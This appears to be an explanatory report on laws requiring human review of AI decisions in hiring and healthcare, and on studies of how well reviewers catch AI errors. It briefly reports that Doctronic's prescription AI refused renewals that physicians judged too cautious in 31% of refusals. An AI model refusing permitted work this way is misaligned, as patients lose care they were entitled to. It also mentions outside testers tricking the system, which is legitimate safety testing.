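The adopted rules give the employer 45 days to finish the review and forbid using AI to help with it. The standard is demanding, but it applies only after a bad outcome and only if the person asks for a review. An applicant who asks on the thirtieth day could wait another 45 days, and someone else may have started the job by then.

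The employer has to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". If 380 rejected applicants each asked for a ten-minute review, the reviews would take more than 63 hours. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists cost, potential harm and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors under the adopted rules. A company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

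Patients get much less from this law than job applicants do. It exempts most health providers and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and they can include it with other notices. A Colorado hospital would have to tell a rejected nurse what role its hiring software played, but would not have to tell a patient what role software played in their treatment. It would have to explain the software's role if it used such software to decide whether a patient qualified for financial assistance.

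### Uses that review cannot make lawful

Nevada generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, bars them from using it to determine therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans. In both states, prohibited uses remain unlawful even if a therapist checks the output. Illinois likewise bars therapists from using AI for one task, detecting clients' emotions or mental states, even if they review the result.

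From January 2027, California's AB 1883 will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. The EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

A ban avoids relying on a reviewer who may miss errors. That is a strong reason for a ban when errors are hard to detect, as with a program's guess about what someone feels. But a ban also prevents useful work. A careful therapist in Rhode Island can't use AI to determine a treatment plan, even if it would have suggested something valuable she had overlooked. Bans are also hard to enforce when professionals use chatbots secretly, as Declan's therapist did.

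States differ even more on chatbots used without a therapist. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI mental health chatbots. Utah permits them if they disclose that they are AI. Colorado doesn't ban them, but from January 2027 it will prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

### One shortlist under four laws

In this version of the earlier example, the employer's software ranks 400 applicants, a manager approves the top 20 for interviews, and the employer rejects the other 380 without anyone opening their applications. The table compares a manager who looks only at the scores with one who carefully reads the 20 shortlisted applications. It assumes the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply.

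| Law | Manager sees only scores | Manager reads the 20 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies | Very probably applies |
| California's privacy rules | Apply | Uncertain for the 380 |
| Connecticut's 2026 act | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably applies to the 380 |

The result is clearest under Colorado's law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a manager who mainly interviews the highest-ranked applicants, and warns that the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome. A manager who read the 20 applications could show that she reviewed those people independently, but she would have no such evidence for the other 380.

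A manager who sees only the scores fails California's test because she hasn't analysed any other relevant information. If she reads the 20 applications, the employer can argue that a human chose whom to interview and that the rules don't apply. A rejected applicant can reply that nobody analysed anything about him except his rank. His argument seems stronger, because the test requires a person to consider the information relevant to the decision. But regulators could agree with the employer that choosing 20 people from 400 was a single decision.

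The test under Connecticut's act is whether the technology was a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A ranking that eliminated 95% of applicants would seem to meet it, even if the manager read the remaining applications carefully. The act took effect on October 1, 2026, so employers there can't wait until January as they can under the Colorado and California rules.

Under the GDPR, the 380 rejections appear to be solely automated decisions, because nobody considered those applicants. Britain's ICO reached that conclusion about a similar case under UK law. The employer would need to show that automated rejection was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Employers will find it difficult to rely on consent in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

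The applicant ranked 21st would therefore have different rights under each law. In Colorado, he would learn what role the ranking played and could ask for human review where commercially reasonable. In California, if the rules applied, he would get notice beforehand and could ask for an explanation, but he might have no right to a human appeal because of the hiring exception. Under the GDPR, he could challenge the automated rejection itself as unlawful.

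### Who checks that the review was real

None of these American laws appears to require regulators to test whether reviewers catch errors. Enforcement depends largely on complaints and investigations, which is also a weakness of New York City's Local Law 144. A patient in California who receives a message without an AI notice can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor reviewed an AI draft, or the clinic broke the law.

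In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, businesses will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before he can take action, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which suggests that a careless human review is unlikely to be an early priority. The Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise isn't binding.

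The act requires businesses to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year on actions filed and opportunities given to correct violations. These reports will show how often he acts, but they won't count poor human reviews that he never learns about.

California's privacy agency and attorney general can seek fines of up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 for intentional ones, at the 2025–2026 rates. If they counted each of the 380 rejected applicants as one unintentional violation, the maximum would be about $1 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and lets individuals sue for compensation.

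Colorado's act doesn't create a new right to sue, but it affects lawsuits under existing discrimination law. Courts must divide fault between the software's developer and its user according to how much each contributed. The act also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discriminatory conduct, unless the user applied the tool in a way that a compliant developer had not intended. An employer's vendor couldn't use such a term to shift its share of the blame to the employer. A vendor's responsibility for discrimination is also in dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*.

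### The veto of SB 903

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 903 on September 30, 2026, the same day the state enacted SB 947. SB 903 would have prohibited companies from offering psychotherapy through AI chatbots and let therapists use AI for therapeutic decisions only with a licensed professional's review and approval. The bill had passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

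Newsom considered the bill too broad and objected that it would limit the tools clinicians could use, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". Supporters argued that the bill kept clinicians involved in care, while opponents said clinicians would have to keep approving routine AI activity.

The case against requiring human sign-off is strongest when software applies a simple rule. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. If software adds up the scores and flags totals of 10 or more, a therapist's approval contributes very little. At one minute each, approving 300 questionnaires a week would take five hours that she could spend with patients. She might start approving them in bulk, which would satisfy the law but not protect patients.

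But a routine step can have serious consequences. The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. A patient who answers 3 to that question and 0 to the others scores only 3, so software that used only the total would classify someone with frequent suicidal thoughts as low-risk. If the clinic then put that patient at the end of a long waiting list, no therapist would see them soon enough to notice the mistake.

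A narrower bill could exempt simple calculations and require a clinician's approval only when software interprets what a patient says or when its result would delay or deny care. Clinicians would then have fewer decisions to approve and more time for each. The bill would also need to make sure the exempt calculations were safe, for instance by sending any worrying answer to the ninth question to a clinician. Newsom invited a narrower version, and the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, has said he will reintroduce the legislation in the session that begins on December 7.

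Starting January 1, 2027, California's AB 1979 will prohibit health facilities, with limited exceptions, from using AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently. The law may not apply to companies that sell therapy chatbots directly to the public, which SB 903 would have covered.

### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and opposing "cumbersome regulation". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

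A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over Colorado's AI law has already delayed enforcement. A court order requested by both sides bars the attorney general from enforcing SB 26-189 until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected motion to block it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Employers must still comply from January 1, but the state may not enforce the law until some time after that.

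The main argument for a national standard is that a company hiring in several states has to follow a different definition of human involvement in each. The same shortlist can require an explanation in Colorado but possibly not in California. But a weak national standard would take away protections that people in some states already have. Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules instead. Bills introduced in July and September 2026 would restrict health insurers' use of AI without clinicians, but neither has become law.

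The federal government has also proposed reducing the information available to people who review AI in healthcare. Since 2025, federal certification rules have required many suppliers of electronic health records to give users details about predictive tools, including their purpose, inputs, training data and known limitations. In December 2025, ONC, the office that regulates these records, proposed removing the requirement as part of a plan to reduce the burden on developers.

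Removing the requirement for suppliers to describe their tools would save them work, and busy clinicians may seldom read the descriptions. But hospitals can use them when choosing a tool and deciding what reviewers should check. If a hospital doesn't know that a tool ignores medication lists, it can't warn its doctors to check them. Hospitals could still demand this information in their contracts, though a small clinic would have less bargaining power than a large health system.

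## Tests of ways to improve human review

Laws on human review usually specify who must check an AI output but do little to help that person find its mistakes. Researchers have tested several ways to help, nearly all in healthcare.

### Warning marks beside the AI's advice

Reviewers could use their time better if they were warned which outputs were most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained to use AI. The same team had earlier found that trained physicians made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

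A randomly chosen group also saw a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a score and coloured mark beside each recommendation. To produce the mark, three language models from different companies each generated a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The mark was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences.

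Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9 points). That score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians missed wrong advice. The physicians saw the colours and the accuracy figure together, so it's impossible to tell which helped more.

The marks may also work less well in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the outputs are wrong. Suppose a mark turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of the red marks are justified. If a clinic has 1,000 drafts and 5% are wrong, the mark turns red for 40 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones, so 70% of the red marks are false alarms. Doctors might learn to ignore the marks. The other ten wrong drafts would have no red mark, like 855 of the correct ones, so doctors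 would have even less reason to look at them closely.

The method also requires three extra AI assessments of every output. These can all miss the same errors, especially since one of the models, GPT-5.1, was assessing advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

An explanation could give reviewers something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in different formats.

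| Format of the advice | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who repeated a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct.

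Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. The higher accuracy of the group that saw reasoning may have come partly from better AI answers or from greater willingness to accept correct ones. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That restriction also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

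The result for ranked lists is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Radiologists may have assumed that the AI's first choice was safe because it had already weighed the alternatives. These figures are a rough guide, since the AI's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and some of these cases differed between formats. Explanations also take time to read, with the step-by-step version averaging 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis.

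Another format lists what would change the advice. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), an AI system presented treatment options with the conditions for each and the tests still needed. The 250 physicians in the study wrote plans, which were scored out of 100 for meeting experts' requirements. Plans scored 66 with this system, 61 with a reference search tool and 53 without help. The format could reduce omissions, but the study did not test whether physicians noticed when the AI's options were wrong.

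### Writing, editing or instructing

The way doctors correct AI drafts could affect how often they do so. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of writing answers to common questions about cataract surgery, with nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital. For each of 144 questions, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change and saw additions in green and deletions in red. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

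| Method | Average time per answer | Drafts changed | Average time when the doctor wrote or changed something | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | – | 52 seconds | 14 of 144 |
| Editing directly | 28 seconds | 24% | 50 seconds | 7 of 144 |
| Instructing the AI | 46 seconds | 35% | 85 seconds | 5 of 144 |

Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that doctors did not edit. They spent an average of about 21 seconds on each of these, which is enough to read a short draft once. If a clinic had doctors correct more drafts, it would therefore save less time.

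Doctors found instructing the AI the least tiring method, and their colleagues rated the resulting answers as significantly less harmful than directly edited ones. But this method was slow when a draft needed several changes, and two answers took seven rounds of instructions. The AI also sometimes introduced new mistakes, so doctors had to recheck the revised text.

The doctors caught some clear errors, such as a draft telling patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, although they do use needles for some steps. They were less likely to correct advice they merely disagreed with. One doctor would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". That would be reasonable if the hospital had agreed on one week, since patients would get consistent advice, but if nobody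 had decided, the AI's draft in effect set the hospital's policy.

The study had only nine doctors, no planted errors and no patient records to check, so it gives better evidence about the effort of editing than about how many dangerous errors each method would catch.

### Software that checks drafts

A second AI system can check a draft before the doctor sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* describes one that Stanford researchers built. They first needed a list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers proposed a first version, a language model suggested additions while reading 1,000 messages, and a physician revised the result. The final list has 59 types of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias and privacy.

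The checker reads the patient's message, the draft and information from the chart. It also retrieves up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent. One step checks whether the draft contains an error, and another assigns a type from the list. The past replies help because they show how the clinic usually handles such a request. For example, a draft might give medically sound advice but send the patient to the wrong department.

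A physician independently labelled 100 drafts. The checker's labels matched the physician's exactly for 50 drafts when it used past replies and for 33 when it didn't. With past replies, it found 59 of the 102 errors the physician had identified (58%) and flagged another 75 that the physician had not. More than half of its warnings were false alarms by the physician's labels, though another physician might have judged some of them differently.

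The checker also flagged fewer clinical reasoning problems and more communication problems than the physician did. A doctor who relied on it could spend time on wording while missing a medical error. It might still help a doctor who reads every draft, but it would be a poor way to decide which drafts to skip.

When the researchers ran the checker on 1,570 drafts, it found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. Clinicians seem to have rejected many of the worst drafts, such as those with the wrong patient's name. Some subtler problems were relatively more common in the drafts they used, including failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care and failing to mention warning signs.

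This fits the evidence that reviewers have trouble noticing omissions, but supports it only weakly. The checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so a change of one or two could reverse the pattern. The comparison also uses the original drafts, and clinicians may have fixed some of these errors before sending their replies. The researchers tested the checker on stored messages, so it is unknown whether its warnings would lead doctors to send safer replies.

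### AI that checks the clinician's work

Having the AI check the human's work, instead of the reverse, avoids some of these problems. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians write their own notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, and a tool called AI Consult checks them in the background. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow mark means it has advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship.

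In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who found a congenital heart defect.

Like the PreA reports on patients' phones, AI Consult's advice has no effect unless the clinician acts on it. The disadvantage is that AI Consult doesn't reduce the amount clinicians have to write.

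*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to the AI tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access. Those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For treatment, that meant about one fewer visit with an error for every 14 visits. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyse it.

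The warnings alone did little in the first weeks. Visits ended with a red warning unresolved 35% to 40% of the time, both for clinicians who saw the warnings and for those whose warnings the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to coach others, and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians also began to avoid the problems that triggered red warnings, which suggests they were learning from the warnings.

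Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the rated visits where the tool's final mark for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. These percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a clinician who treated green as approval would miss many problems.

### The Penda trial of patients' health

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. About half of the officers were randomly assigned to use the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

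Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, which is the figure WEMU reports. But the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that patients did better with AI. The adjustment mattered because the groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one, the AI group treated 1,088 patients and the other group 401.

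Treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to one of the researchers. Expert reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records. This result supports Korom and colleagues' findings but has the same weakness. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to complete them, so it could improve the notes more than the care.

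Reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed 57%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. In this setting, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The trial did not add incentives to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues had found much smaller effects before Penda began its coaching.

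The AI cost about four cents per patient, less than the estimated 15-cent saving on antibiotics. The four-cent figure excludes coaching, software maintenance and staff time. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

### AI that takes the history

AI can also gather information and leave the medical advice to a physician. Google researchers tested this with g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any individual advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit the note and message, and then send the message or arrange a follow-up.

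*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared g-AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, with two human groups in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. One group was less experienced physicians, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE and both human groups had to take a history without giving advice, and experienced physicians then reviewed the cases. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed plans higher than those of both human groups, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

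The rule against giving advice suited the chatbot better than the clinicians, because physicians normally examine and advise patients as they talk. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The design protects patients from hearing unchecked advice, but the reviewing physician can still anchor on the AI's proposed diagnosis and plan. In one case, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and a physician who read only the note could easily miss this. Hiding the diagnosis and plan until the physician had read the conversation and formed an opinion might help, though it would take longer. The study did not test this or plant errors in the notes.

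### Utah's staged removal of review

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing whether AI can eventually renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. The state agreed to suspend some of its rules for the pilot. The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It can't renew controlled drugs or change a dose.

In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems, a prescription benefits manager, says the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients retrospectively. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says Doctronic will check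 10% of cases. The last phase relies on random samples.

The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after it began. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share of renewal recommendations that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28% of prescriptions, and physicians thought 31% of these refusals were too cautious.

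These figures are encouraging, but automation bias could also produce high agreement if physicians see the AI's recommendation first. That agreement could then become a reason to remove the physician. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Utah has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if its physicians decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

The first phase is also too small to detect rare dangers. If one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong and each patient had one renewal, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no serious error among 250 patients. Among 1,250 patients, the chance would fall to 8%. Both figures assume reviewers catch every serious error.

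The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

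Utah has since extended this approach to new prescriptions. In October, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe creams and gels for acne. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards in weekly batches, and then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because their side effects are usually mild. But a monthly sample does little to protect an individual patient. If five prescriptions in a month were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and the patient might already have used the treatment for weeks.

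Another company, August AI, plans to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, starting with lower-risk drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement includes clearer liability terms, better access to health records and outside evaluation. The company also needs the state's written approval before reducing human oversight. Requiring approval is safer than reducing oversight automatically after a fixed number of patients, provided the state asks for evidence that reviewers would have noticed errors.

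### What organisations can do

A hospital could measure its miss rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its doctors catch. The software would have to stop any planted error from reaching a patient. If doctors missed 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate its miss rate at roughly 30% to 50%. Five planted errors would be too few to estimate one doctor's miss rate reliably. Evans and colleagues' mammography study showed that researchers can add test cases to routine work, but none of the studies described here tested whether regular planted errors make reviewers more careful. Doctors might also resent planted errors as traps, especially if managers used the results to discipline them.

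Checking a random sample of approved outputs is easier than planting errors and avoids the risk of sending one out. Before expanding an earlier version of AI Consult, Penda reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. Sampling can reveal common problems, but finding rare ones takes many cases. It also works only if the second reviewer doesn't simply trust the first reviewer's approval.

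Workload limits address a likely cause of missed errors. If a proper check takes one minute, a doctor with 60 drafts needs an hour. If the hospital allows only 20 minutes, most drafts won't get a proper check. Under a limit, the hospital must hire more staff or let patients wait longer. The evidence that workload increases automation bias supports such limits, but the studies did not test a particular maximum.

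Software can also block a doctor from sending a draft they haven't opened. This would stop the most careless approvals, but a doctor can open a draft without reading it. Similarly, clinicians at Penda had to acknowledge every red warning, but in early results they still left the problems unresolved about as often as colleagues who saw no warnings.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the results of these checks. A named person could change the prompts, reduce the workload or switch off the tool if the miss rate rose. Penda's clinical leaders had a similar role when they tracked unresolved warnings and arranged coaching, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the faster software.

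In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health and technology organisations, issued voluntary guidance on using AI. They recommend that hospitals set up formal governance, monitor AI tools after introducing them, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The recommendations are sensible, but they are not evidence that hospitals catch more errors by following them.

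### Using these methods in therapy and hiring

None of these studies tested the methods in therapy or hiring. Some of the methods would be easy to adapt, but others need a clear right answer.

| Method | Evidence in healthcare | Therapy | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured warnings | Trial with written cases | Possible for factual errors in notes | Difficult for judgements of job fit |
| Person works first, AI checks | Trials in clinics | Therapist writes a short note before AI looks for gaps | Manager rates applications before seeing scores |
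| Planted errors | Used to measure misses, not tested as a remedy | Errors in notes from acted sessions | Strong invented applications with low scores |
| Sampling approved outputs | In use, effect on errors untested | Needs client consent and strict privacy | Should include rejected applicants |
| Workload limits, send blocks and a named owner | Mostly recommendations | Easy to adapt | Easy to adapt |

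Having the person work before seeing the AI's output seems especially useful in therapy. A therapist who writes "said home was fine, but seemed upset" before opening the AI draft has recorded an impression that the transcript may not contain. This might take a minute per session.

A hiring manager who rates all 400 applications before seeing the software's scores gives up most of the time saved. She could instead rate a random 20 before seeing their scores, compare her ratings with the software's, and investigate any large differences. The best order may also depend on the task. Bogers found that candidate lists were fairest when recruiters saw the AI's recommendations and then searched for more people themselves.

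The employer could plant invented applications to test whether the manager ever looks beyond the shortlist. If it gave ten strong ones low scores and she opened none of them, the employer would know that her review doesn't protect applicants whom the software wrongly ranks low. The results could also help show whether the employer meets the legal tests of meaningful review.
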